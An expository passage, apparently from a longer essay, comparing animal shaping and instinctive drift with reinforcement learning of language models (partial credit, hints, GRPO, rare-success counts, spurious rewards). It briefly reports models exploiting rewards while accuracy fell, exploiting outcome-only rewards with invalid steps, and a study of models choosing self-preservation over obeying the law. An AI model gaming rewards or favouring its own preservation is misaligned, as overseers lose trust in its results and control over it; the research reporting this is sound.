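Their guarantee covers only which behavior is best, so a badly chosen potential can still send the program exploring in the wrong direction and slow its learning. The ideal potential of a state is the total reward that the best route from it would earn. In Klassen's example, these totals are 97, 98, 99 and 100, with 0 for the goal. Every forward move then scores exactly 0 and every backward move −2, so the score for a single move shows whether it was right. But a designer who knew these totals would hardly need to train the program, so in practice designers estimate them. For a grid in which moves went reliably in the intended direction only 80 percent of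 the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of moves still needed as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, this bonus has the same effect as changing the learner's starting estimates of how good each act is. The bonus is therefore more like the inherited predispositions that help a squirrel open a nut than a trainer's changing requirements. It affects what the learner tries early on without changing which behavior earns the most reward.

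### Partial credit for programs that almost work

A language model begins reinforcement learning with a large repertoire, but it still fails some problems on every attempt. Many trainers use *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to the same problem and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. Training makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. If every answer fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. At a success rate of one in a thousand, a group of 16 answers has a 98 percent chance of containing no success.

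Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested a solution to this problem with their benchmark DELTA. They used Manufactoria, a puzzle game from 2010 in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tapes they carry. The team invented a small programming language for describing the factories, so pretraining data could not have included solutions written in it. The main experiment used 742 training problems and 100 test problems, each requiring a factory that accepts tapes containing a particular sequence of colors. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of them, even with 128 attempts at each.

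Rewarding only fully correct programs produced no improvement. The team then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This score rose for about 100 training steps and leveled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. From that point, the team again rewarded only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, less than 1 percent of programs were fully correct. Then the rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100 percent, and the trained model solved the test problems too. The team calls this *grokking*, a term for abrupt improvement after a long period of little visible progress.

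The tiny success rate mattered because the model made so many attempts. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 in all. At one success in 10,000 attempts, a correct program would turn up about every 13 steps, and GRPO could then reinforce it. The original 128 failures do not show that the model's chance of success was zero, but the model did not start to improve in training without the partial credit.

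Partial credit resembles shaping in that it rewards approximations the learner already produces, and it can fail as the cyclist's bonus did. A program that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is correct, which may be one reason the score leveled off. When the team stopped giving partial credit, such programs earned nothing, just as a pigeon no longer gets food for looking at the ball.

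But no animal trainer would raise the requirement so far in one jump. Skinner's rat pressed more and more weakly when most of its presses stopped earning food, and an animal that went almost unrewarded for as long as this model did would probably give up. GRPO does not cause this kind of extinction, because when every answer in a group fails, each score equals the average and the failures do not make any answer less likely. The model could therefore keep what it had learned from partial credit until a rare success occurred.

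Sun and colleagues saw the same long wait and sudden jump in a 14-billion-parameter model from another family. But the method failed on a harder set of Manufactoria problems, where partial credit rose slightly and then leveled off, and the model never produced a fully correct program.

The team also tried a *curriculum*, in which easier problems come before harder ones, in place of partial credit. The model first learned three basic kinds of problem. It then practiced either recognizing color patterns or treating the colors as binary digits and comparing the resulting numbers. Practice with patterns led to near-complete success on the target problems, which also involve finding patterns. Performance stayed low after practice with binary numbers, although it was about equally difficult. Intermediate steps have to be easy enough and also lead toward the target, as do the approximations an animal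 trainer rewards.

Larger projects combine these methods. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a model that designs molecules. In an early stage, one version of the model earned half credit for a molecule that had the right chemical formula but missed the other requirements. In the final stage, accuracy earned either full credit or none. The team also kept a pool of problems that the model had recently solved on some attempts but not others, and drew part of each training batch from it. Without this pool, all the attempts at a problem could get the same score up to 90 percent of the time, and the model would learn almost nothing from them.

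When the reward stays at zero, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends training the model on worked examples and then trying partial credit. If the model starts to exploit the extra rewards, Verma makes them depend on a correct answer. In one training run Verma mentions, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Partial solutions as hints

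Partial credit requires a way to score incomplete success, which is easy for a program with many test cases but harder for a mathematical proof. Trainers can instead give the model the beginning of a correct solution and reward it for finishing. Roboticists had used a similar idea. Robohub's *Reverse curriculum generation for reinforcement learning agents* describes a robot that had to put a ring on a peg. Penalizing the ring's distance from the bottom of the peg produced unwanted behavior, so the researchers proposed starting the robot close to the goal, where even random movements sometimes succeed, and then moving the start further away. The young black rats that stole half-opened pine cones from their mothers also began near the end of the task.

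In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) tested adjustable hints on about 6,800 difficult mathematics problems with known solutions. The program gave the model the start of a solution and checked every ten steps how often the model finished correctly. It then lengthened or shortened the hints to keep the success rate near 50 percent. Over the last fifth of training, it reduced the maximum hint length to zero.

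The 50 percent target follows from how GRPO learns. If a share *p* of the answers is correct, the variance of their scores is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. A group of eight answers with four correct contains 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to contrast, while a group with one correct contains only seven. When Beliaev tried other targets, 12.5 percent gave clearly worse results, but targets between 37.5 and 62.5 percent did about equally well. The bell-curve calculation for shaping animals also supported rewarding about half of all responses, although for a different reason.

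The table shows how often a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 1,000 new problems of the same kind without hints. The three training methods used the same amount of computation, apart from some preparation for the adjustable hints.

| Training | Problems solved on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 30.1% |
| Hints of fixed length | 36.2% |
| Adjustable hints, withdrawn by the end | 48.2% |

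Beliaev also looked at the problems the model had failed on all 16 attempts before training. After training, it solved about 17 percent of them on a single attempt without a hint. It could probably have solved some of these before training if given more attempts, because a model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem will fail 16 times in a row 44 percent of the time. The gap between 30.1 and 48.2 percent is stronger evidence that the hints helped.

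Dog trainers do something similar when they *lure* a dog into position with food or guide its body by hand. Both methods produce the act so the trainer can reward it without waiting for approximations. But the dog may learn to follow the food and do nothing when the hand is empty, so trainers withdraw the lure. Beliaev's model depended less on its hints. Even when the hints continued to the end of training, it solved 44.8 percent of the new problems without them. One reason may be that training reinforced only the part of the solution the model wrote itself. The hint changed where the model started, much as an animal might start a maze halfway along.

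At least one large developer, Baidu, has adopted the method. Its *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding the first part of a worked line of reasoning to hard problems and revealing less of it as the model improves. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) instead describes helping the model before reinforcement learning, by training it on a combination of its own reasoning and expert solutions, so that there are some successes to reward later.

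### A rodent trainer's proposals

Late in 2025, a neuroscientist who had trained rats and mice for 20 years posted six lessons from animal training that developers of language models might be neglecting. The neuroscientist left out several techniques, including shaping and teaching sequences forward or backward, because they seemed either widely used already or less promising. The neuroscientist did not say which reason applied to shaping, but the experiments with partial credit and hints are consistent with it being widely used already.

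One proposal was to mark the exact step at which a model's reasoning goes right or wrong, as a clicker marks the moment of a dog's correct movement. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a large body of existing work that tests this idea under the name *process rewards*, with a checker judging each segment of a model's reasoning. The main difficulty is that judging a step in a proof takes expertise or another trained model, whereas a dog trainer can see at once whether the dog has sat down. The paper's method avoids training such a model by giving partial credit for progress along a reference solution.

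The neuroscientist also suggested showing a model the right response immediately after a mistake and then repeating the question, much as a rat that picks the wrong door can see where the food was and try again. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar method. When all of a model's attempts at a question fail, a second model reads one failed attempt and the correct solution, then writes several hints. The first model tries again with each hint. Training favors hints that lead to successes likely to carry over to the question without a hint.

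Sun and colleagues tried giving the model less help, showing it the test cases its program had failed and letting it continue writing. Combined with replaying earlier successes, this made the sudden improvement come sooner but made training less stable. The model often kept its wrong solution despite the feedback, which showed it where the program failed but not how to fix it.

The neuroscientist was most enthusiastic about starting to train for good behavior as soon as a model does anything recognizably good or bad. Newly weaned rats learn arbitrary discriminations faster and more reliably than adults do. The experiments with partial credit and hints all began with models that had finished pretraining, so they do not test this proposal. The comparison with young rats is also uncertain, because a rat's brain becomes less changeable with age, whereas engineers choose how much each round of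 training changes a model.

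## Language models that learned only what they had seen succeed

Partial credit and hints help a model that almost never solves a problem, because reward can strengthen only what the model does at least occasionally. This limit is hard to test in a language model because its repertoire is enormous, and an answer that never appears in a hundred attempts may appear in the next ten thousand. Some researchers have therefore compared models with different habits. Others have trained small models from scratch so that they knew in advance how often each would produce the rewarded behavior.

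### Two models and a number game

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the game Countdown. The player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models had 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, with four attempts at each problem. A correct answer earned one point and a correct format earned a tenth of a point.

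Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60 percent correct and Llama at about 30 percent.

The team used another language model to count four habits in the answers: checking a result against the target (verification), abandoning an approach that is not working (backtracking), setting intermediate goals, and reasoning backward from the target. Before training, Qwen did all four substantially more often than Llama. Verification and backtracking increased as Qwen improved, while Llama showed little of either throughout training. A Llama with 70 billion parameters showed more of the habits than the small one but still rarely backtracked.

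These two habits, noticing a wrong total and starting again, would help a model because they let it try several ideas in one answer. Without them, it earns the reward only if its first idea is right. When a later idea works, the reward strengthens the checking and restarting along with the correct sum.

But Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, including the text they learned from, so the comparison alone cannot show that these habits caused the different results. The team therefore gave Llama the habits and repeated the training.

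### Teaching the habits first

For this *priming*, the team instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, to write 1,000 Countdown solutions using particular habits, then trained Llama on them. After priming with solutions that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning.

Longer answers alone did not have this effect. In two control conditions, the example solutions contained either no reasoning or meaningless filler as long as the real reasoning, and Llama reached only about 30 to 35 percent. Priming with empty reasoning even harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the habits it already had.

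The team also primed Llama with solutions that showed the right habits but ended in wrong answers, and the model did just as well as with correct ones. A solution with a wrong answer can still show how to give up on a failed sum and try another. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to reach correct answers, because it rewards only those. *How Much Backtracking is Enough* (2025) describes a similar comparison, in which a larger Qwen model was primed on its own correct or incorrect solutions. After reinforcement learning, the two versions solved 37.5 and 40.5 percent of Countdown problems, so correctness again made little difference.

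When Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with all four habits, reinforcement learning made verification and backtracking more frequent and the other two less frequent. A trainer can therefore prime a model with some habits that turn out to be useless, as long as useful ones are among them.

Priming on Countdown might have taught Llama something specific to the game, so the team also tried changing its pretraining. They took mathematical web pages that contained the four habits and had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama trained on 8.3 million tokens of this text and then matched Qwen on Countdown. A control version trained on the same amount of mathematical text with few signs of the habits improved only slightly. *OctoThinker Revisiting Mid Training In the Era of RL Scaling* also reports that extra training before reinforcement learning produced a model that far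 outperformed Llama-3.2 and matched Qwen. *SkillFactory* describes a way to prime a model without using a stronger model, by rearranging its own answers into examples of the missing skills.

These experiments are good evidence that the habits caused Llama's improvement, but weaker evidence that the habits are necessary, because unprimed Llama also improved somewhat and the experiments used only one game. The study does not establish how rare a habit can be before reward fails to strengthen it. Finding that threshold requires controlling the habit's starting rate.

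### A key that may have stopped working

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) got this control by writing all of a model's pretraining data. They invented a text puzzle in which obstacles such as a locked chest block the exit from a room. Each obstacle has two tools next to it, for example a key and a hammer. The player earns a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a limited number of moves.

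Normally the key opens the chest 80 percent of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed attempt produces the word "nothing" in both kinds of game, so the player has to decide how many failures of the key justify trying the hammer.

Let ν be the probability that the lock has changed, before the player tries anything. A changed lock makes *k* failures in a row certain. With a normal lock, each failure has a probability of 0.2, so *k* failures have a probability of 0.2^*k*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lock has changed after *k* failures is

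π(*k*) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν)0.2^*k*).

If 5 percent of locks change, this gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 21 percent after one failure, 57 percent after two and 87 percent after three.

Suppose the player has time for only one more attempt. The hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π). The hammer is the better choice when π is greater than 0.8(1 − π), which happens when π is above about 44 percent. An ideal player therefore tries the key twice and then switches.

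The team generated 9 million games and trained small language models on them from scratch. The simulated player in these games hedged by switching to the hammer with probability π(*k*) instead of always making the best choice, and the models learned to hedge in the same way. After one failure they chose the hammer 22 percent of the time, and after two failures 56 percent.

Reinforcement learning made the models choose the better tool more consistently, rather than making them favor the key because it usually works. The share of hammer choices fell to 10 percent after one failure, when the key was still the better choice, and rose to 77 percent after two. For rules that changed 30 percent of the time, the hammer was already the better choice after one failure, and its share at that point rose from 67 to 84 percent. The models' choices no longer matched the true probabilities, but they earned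 more reward.

### When the hammer is rare

In these games the models had often seen the player switch at the right time. The team then made switching rare by adding games with a "late player", who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. By changing the mixture of games, they could vary how often the player switched after two failures, from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000.

They trained the model with GRPO, which compares each attempt with its group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all fail or all succeed. On a chest with a changed lock, every attempt that keeps using the key fails. The model can therefore learn to switch from a group of attempts on that chest only if at least one uses the hammer in time and succeeds.

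The limit on moves also matters for this reason. The pretraining games allowed 20 moves, enough for a player to try both tools repeatedly. With that many moves, every attempt could eventually succeed, and the groups would contain no differences to learn from, so the team allowed only four to seven.

When the switch had appeared once in 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs with groups of four attempts learned it. When it had appeared once in 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs did. In these runs, the models' small initial probability of switching fell by between a quarter and a half. The key still worked on most chests, so reward kept making the models more likely to use it and less likely to use the hammer. Enquist and colleagues imagined an inexperienced predator that neglects large prey for the same reason.

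### Runs that learned every rule or none

The team tested the models on nine obstacles in the puzzle, each with its own usual tool. Runs usually learned to switch on all nine or on none, rather than only on the obstacles where they had happened to succeed. Of 210 runs at different levels of rarity, 138 learned to switch on none of the obstacles, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some.

Even runs with identical settings could end differently. The team says a run "takes off" if the model learns more than half of the rules. At the rarest level at which any run took off, 10 of 30 did. A researcher who tried only one run at that level could easily have concluded either that reward could teach this skill or that it could not.

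Group size also affected how many runs took off, though every run made 102,400 attempts. When the switch was most common, nine runs in ten took off with groups of 4 or 16 attempts, three in ten with groups of 64, and one in ten with groups of 256. The number of attempts that succeeded with the hammer was about the same for every group size, so it does not explain the difference.

### Counting successful groups

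What predicted the outcome was the number of groups with at least one winning switch. If each attempt has a chance *q* of switching in time and winning, a group of *N* attempts contains no such success with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. Over *M* groups, the expected number of successful groups is therefore

*D* = *M*[1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*].

With groups of 16, the 102,400 attempts make 6,400 groups. If *q* is 0.0005, the chance that a group contains a success is 1 − 0.9995^16 = 0.008, which gives about 51 such groups. If *q* is 0.0001, there are about 10.

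The team fitted a curve to 400 runs, which gives the probability of taking off as

1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ *D*)).

A run's chance of success is about 10 percent with 10 successful groups, reaches one half at about 35, and is about 70 percent with 51. A fivefold difference in a very small success rate can therefore determine whether a run is likely to succeed or fail, but a researcher who sampled a few hundred answers beforehand would probably see no successes at either rate. The team avoided this problem by calculating the success rate directly from the probabilities the model assigned to each move.

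This calculation assumes *q* is the same for every problem, but the hammer works only on changed locks. Suppose *q* is 0.01 on the 5 percent of problems with a changed lock and zero on the rest. The average is still 0.0005, but the successes cluster in fewer groups.

| Attempts per group | Groups with a changed lock | Expected winning attempts | Expected successful groups | Chance of taking off |
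|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 51 | 50 | 69% |
| 16 | 320 | 51 | 48 | 66% |
| 64 | 80 | 51 | 38 | 53% |
| 256 | 20 | 51 | 18 | 23% |

Large groups waste successes because several can fall in the same group. One success is enough to point the model toward the hammer, and a second adds little. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found the same pattern, although the real success rates varied from problem to problem.

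The count also predicted how longer training would affect the switch that none of the 90 runs had learned. The team trained the model on the version that appeared once in 232 decisions, using four and eight times the original training budget. The curve predicted that 15.1 of the 20 runs would learn it, and 15 did. The model had been capable of learning the switch, but the original training had been too short. By the same calculation, half of the runs would learn a switch ten times rarer if the budget were about 40 times the original.

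Success on a repeated problem counted as much as success on a new one. With groups of 256, 1 of 10 runs took off when the model saw 400 problems once, and 10 of 10 took off when it saw the same problems eight times. Repetition helped slightly more than the formula predicts, because practicing a problem made the model more likely to succeed on it the next time.

Thorndike had suspected that if successes came too far apart, the effect of one would wear off before the next. In the puzzle models, spreading the same 1,600 problems over four times as many training steps made no difference, but restarting the training did. When the team used the whole training budget for one long run, 9 of 10 runs took off. When they divided it into eight short runs, each starting from the base model, at least one of the eight took off in only 3 of 10 cases. Early successes evidently left a useful change in the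 model, even before it had visibly learned anything.

The threshold of 35 successful groups is specific to this puzzle and training method. The team made twelve changes to the method and the size of the model, and in every setting the count of successful groups predicted the results better than the count of attempts or of different problems. Lower learning rates required two to three times as many successful groups, while models from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters needed about the same number. All of these models are tiny by current standards. The team also tested single decisions in OLMo-3-7B, but this normally pretrained model made too many invalid moves to play whole games, so they could not check the count there.

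### Why the skill spread

In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine obstacles during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching to that tool on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. This seems to contradict the principle that reward can strengthen only behavior that occurs.

The explanation depends on what counts as the same act. In every rule, an obstacle has a usual tool, and the alternative is the usual tool for some other obstacle. The model learned this pattern in pretraining from the nine test obstacles and 30 others, and it uses the same internal numbers for all of them. A success with the hammer on the chest therefore strengthens the more general act of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. The model had performed that act successfully many times, although not on the obstacle in question.

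This would also explain why runs learned every rule or none, since every success would strengthen the same general skill. The team did not look inside the models to confirm this. Thorndike saw something similar when a cat that had clawed its way out of one box clawed more in the next, though it still had to find the right thing to claw.

How an experimenter describes a behavior therefore affects whether it seems to have occurred before. The boundaries of an operant depend on what the learner treats as similar. The model learned something it had never done if each obstacle counts as a separate act, but not if switching is a single act, which it had already done and been rewarded for.

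### Shortcuts that pretraining never showed

The hammer was a familiar tool, and the pretraining games contained the switch, though rarely. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) examined a harder case, in which the useful act never appeared in pretraining.

They invented a language of 20 letters with rules for replacing a letter with a longer string. A model could apply a rule forward, to expand a word, or backward, to contract it. If *c* expands to *ae* and *a* expands to *bc*, then *bae* contracts to *bc*, which contracts to *a*. The model learned from long chains of such steps, each applying one rule in one place.

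In reinforcement learning, the model received a long word and had to reduce it to a particular letter in at most 256 tokens. On the easiest of five levels, it could do this one step at a time. On the other four, the shortest step-by-step solution exceeded the limit by one to four steps, so the model had to save space. The reward depended on the format and the final letter, not on whether each step followed the rules.

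The model could save space in two valid ways. A *macro* combines successive steps, such as contracting *bae* directly to *a*. A *parallel* step does two separate contractions at once. For example, if *b* also expands to *dff*, the model can turn *dffae* into *bc* in one step. Pretraining had included neither shortcut. The model could also save space by writing an invalid step that happened to lead to the right letter.

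Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 14 of 80 test problems with 1,024 attempts at each. It solved 10 of the 16 problems on the easiest level, 3 on the second, 1 on the third and none on the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems on the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, even though training had included only the three easier levels.

The model developed its shortcuts in stages. At first, it mainly got better at single steps. Macros began to increase after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500, while parallel steps became common later. By the end, the model was mostly reusing macros from earlier in training rather than finding a new one for each problem.

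The structure of the pretraining data mattered as much as its content. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained another model on data with about the same share of contractions but fewer in a row, and it developed far fewer shortcuts. A macro compresses consecutive steps, and this model had been trained on fewer of those. Epstein's pigeons that had learned to climb and peck, but not to push the box toward a target, had a similar problem.

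### Copying successes is not enough

A simpler way to use reward, called *rejection fine-tuning*, is to keep only the successful answers and train the model to imitate them. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared it with GRPO on the same kinds of problems. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first, but its gains soon leveled off, while GRPO kept improving the model, especially on the hardest problems.

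The imitating model tried many different shortcuts, but a large share of them were invalid, and this share stayed high throughout training. Because the reward depended only on the end of each solution, a successful solution could include a useless or invalid step, and the model learned to imitate that step along with the useful ones.

GRPO also gives credit to a whole answer at once, but it learns from the failures too. Suppose that a group has *n* successes and *m* failures, and that a certain kind of step appears in *k*₊ of the successes and *k*₋ of the failures. Whether GRPO makes that step more or less likely depends on the sign of

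*k*₊/*n* − *k*₋/*m*.

In a group with two successes and two failures, an invalid step that appears in one success and both failures scores 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO makes it less likely. Imitation makes the same step more likely because it appeared in a success. A valid shortcut that appears in both successes and neither failure scores +1.

Accidental reinforcement, as in Skinner's explanation of superstition, would strengthen a pigeon's useless movements in the same way as imitation does. Comparing those occasions with ones when the same movement brought no food would correct many of these mistakes. The formula is simplified because it ignores how changing one step affects others, but it fits the large difference in invalid shortcuts between the two methods.

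### The same test with a pretrained model

Each shortcut in the invented language was a fixed string of letters, so the model might have only memorized the strings that earned rewards. To address this, Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on a task in which the names changed from problem to problem.

The model had to simplify logical circuits. It first learned from worked examples to remove one part of a circuit at a time. The examples did not include the shortcuts in the table below, and they used arbitrary symbols in place of familiar names such as AND so that the model could not recall the symbols' meanings. GRPO then rewarded correct final answers of at most 128 tokens.

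Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that it could simplify step by step within the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts at each circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasingly difficult levels. The researchers checked every step of these solutions and found none invalid.

The table shows how often the trained model correctly used each shortcut on circuits where that shortcut applied. X and Y stand for any part of a circuit, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

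| Shortcut | Did the training problems require it? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

In each of the first three shortcuts, the part in parentheses always has the same value. For example, Y XOR Y is always false, so the model can drop it. Practice with two of these shortcuts was enough for the model to use the other, which training had not required. The fourth shortcut works for a different reason, and the model never used it.

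Qwen3-4B had probably met ordinary Boolean algebra in pretraining, so some of what it built may have been knowledge it already had, expressed in new symbols. But the fourth shortcut is a standard textbook rule, and a model that was only recalling textbook algebra should have used it at least occasionally. The results fit better with the model having learned a skill from what it practiced and applied it only to similar cases.

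### New strategies or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new strategies or only makes existing ones more frequent. Verma states the second view strongly in the chapter title "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". The main evidence is a 2025 report by Yue and colleagues that base models often catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. If this view is right, training mostly reduces the number of attempts a model needs to solve problems it could already solve.

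Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of a model's behavior training had to change. On 120 problems from a difficult mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.0 percent on a single attempt, and a version trained by GRPO solved 19.3 percent. The team then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models differed on the most likely next token. They differed at only about 4 percent of positions, yet the combination solved 18.4 percent of the problems, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain from training.

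The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright", and making the base model begin the same way recovered 35 percent of the gain. The trained model's later choices contributed more. Each one changed what the base model wrote next, and the combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. When the team instead inserted the base model's most likely token at the places where the two models differed, accuracy reached only 14.7 percent. The improvement therefore came mostly from tokens that were not the base model's top choice, although it could continue well from them.

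The combination solved 67.5 percent of the problems with 256 attempts at each, while the trained model solved 61.4 percent. Training had made the model more reliable but its answers less varied, much as regular food made the movements of Skinner's rats more uniform.

A trainer who measures only a model's usual behavior can also underestimate how easily it could behave differently. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, worked with a model that reasoned at length before answering even simple factual questions. When they started its response with a few words from another model's direct answer, it tended to answer directly too, and its accuracy rose from 18.9 to 20.7 percent. Reinforcement learning with these openings raised accuracy to 28.3 percent, and the model no longer needed them to answer directly.

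Training may use parts of a base model that don't show in its behavior. Ward, Lin and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity related to backtracking in a base model. Strengthening this pattern made the fine-tuned version backtrack but had no such effect on the base model. The base model apparently contained part of what backtracking requires, and later training connected it to behavior.

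These findings fit the view that training mostly selects and rearranges what a model already has, but they do not support a general rule that reward cannot take a model beyond that. In the key-and-hammer puzzle, longer training succeeded on one of the switches that the 90 failed runs had missed, so those failures no longer look like evidence for such a rule. In the study of invented letters, reward produced a reusable stock of macros even though pretraining contained none.

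A base model that fails 1,024 times in a row may still be able to succeed. If its chance of success is one in 10,000 per attempt, it will fail that many times in a row about 90 percent of the time. Training can involve far more attempts, and it can also change the odds along the way. Suppose a solution needs four independent steps and the model has a 5 percent chance of getting each right. The whole solution then appears on average once in 160,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the chance for each step to 50 percent, the solution appears on average once in 16 attempts.

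For reward to work, a model needs the parts of the solution, some experience of using them in succession, and a high enough success rate on problems that use them. It usually doesn't need to have produced the finished solution already. The pigeon in the flour mill had likewise never swiped at the ball before Skinner rewarded it for looking.

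## Language models that return to habits from pretraining

Reinforcement learning can build new behavior out of what a model learned in pretraining. Pretraining also leaves habits that compete with the new behavior, so a trained model might slip back into one of them, much as the Brelands' pigs slipped back into rooting. Four conditions have to hold before such a relapse deserves the name instinctive drift:

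1. Training has established the new behavior.
2. The new behavior still earns reward.
3. An older behavior gradually displaces it.
4. The change costs the learner reward.

Several studies show habits from pretraining prevailing in language models, but none meets all four conditions. The researchers did not present their results as instinctive drift or make the comparisons with animals below.

The second condition rules out extinction, as well as resurgence, in which an old act returns because its replacement has stopped earning rewards. New training in the opposite direction does not count either, since a pig that roots after a trainer has fed it for rooting is doing what it was trained to do. A language model's weights normally change only during training, so the test applies only while training continues.

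Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal use "drift" in a broader sense. They consider the hypothesis that an AI system that starts with the goals its developers intended will lose them after enough successive modifications. In a small experiment, they gave models dilemmas between obeying the law and preserving themselves. Further training hardly changed one model's choices, while the other's got worse and then better. They called the results inconclusive, and they guess that the hypothesis will turn out to be wrong or harmless. A reader replied that we should expect a model to fall back toward its base model when something breaks its later training. That may be true, but nothing had broken the pigs' training, and the trained behavior would still have earned them food.

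### A model that settled on the worse style

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch so that the researchers knew which habits came from pretraining. The pretraining data combined general mathematical text with collections of solved problems in recognizable styles. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written in two styles of computer code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary English. The team then rewarded the models for correct answers to grade-school word problems and tracked the style of each answer.

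One model with 150 million parameters was pretrained on all three collections. Before it finished its first pass through the training problems, it was writing almost every answer in the TinyGSM style, and its accuracy rose fastest during this change. Its answers also became less varied. Toward the end of training, the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites later work that traces such losses to two causes: training strengthens whatever was already likely under the base model, and small groups of attempts miss the rare successes on hard problems.

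In most of the experiments, the model settled on the style that had been most accurate at the start, which was not always the most common one. One model initially gave 62 percent of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28 percent in the TinyGSM style, but it switched to TinyGSM.

The team then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The new model started with a similar mixture of styles, and its TinyGSM answers were more accurate, but this time it settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 style. Overall accuracy dropped during this shift and fell further near the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of reinforcement learning.

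This result comes closest to instinctive drift, because a worse style took over while correct answers were still earning reward. But the model had learned both styles in pretraining, and training favored the worse one without first using reward to establish the better one, the TinyGSM style. The Brelands' pigs, by contrast, carried coins well for weeks before they began to root.

A model can end up more accurate with a style that starts out less accurate. In a model with a billion parameters, English answers were the rarest at first and TinyGSM answers the most accurate. Training shifted the model to English, and it ended up more accurate than the smaller model trained on the same text. To show that a habit has reduced a model's reward, researchers therefore have to compare results after training, as they did in the experiment with extra OpenMathInstruct1.

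The training method also affected the outcome. With GRPO, the models again settled on one style, but their accuracy often collapsed briefly and then recovered, whereas the pigs' performance did not recover. When the team instead trained the base model to imitate its own correct answers, it shifted only mildly toward one style.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that a habit can grow even when the reward is unrelated to it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and changed only the rule for giving rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. The table shows its gain under each rule.

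| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Most of these gains were associated with the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, 65 percent of its answers contained code, although the model could not run it and had to write the program's output itself. It solved 60.9 percent of problems when it wrote code and 28 percent when it did not. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually reached 95.6 percent.

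GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, so random rewards should strengthen a habit as often as they weaken it. Shao and colleagues attribute the imbalance to *clipping*, which limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can't reach. Clipping therefore never stops random rewards from raising that token's probability, but it does stop them from lowering it much below 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach both of its limits, 0.008 and 0.012, so clipping limits changes in both directions. As a result, random rewards tend to make common tokens more common. When the team turned clipping off, random rewards no longer brought reliable gains, and individual runs got better or worse by chance.

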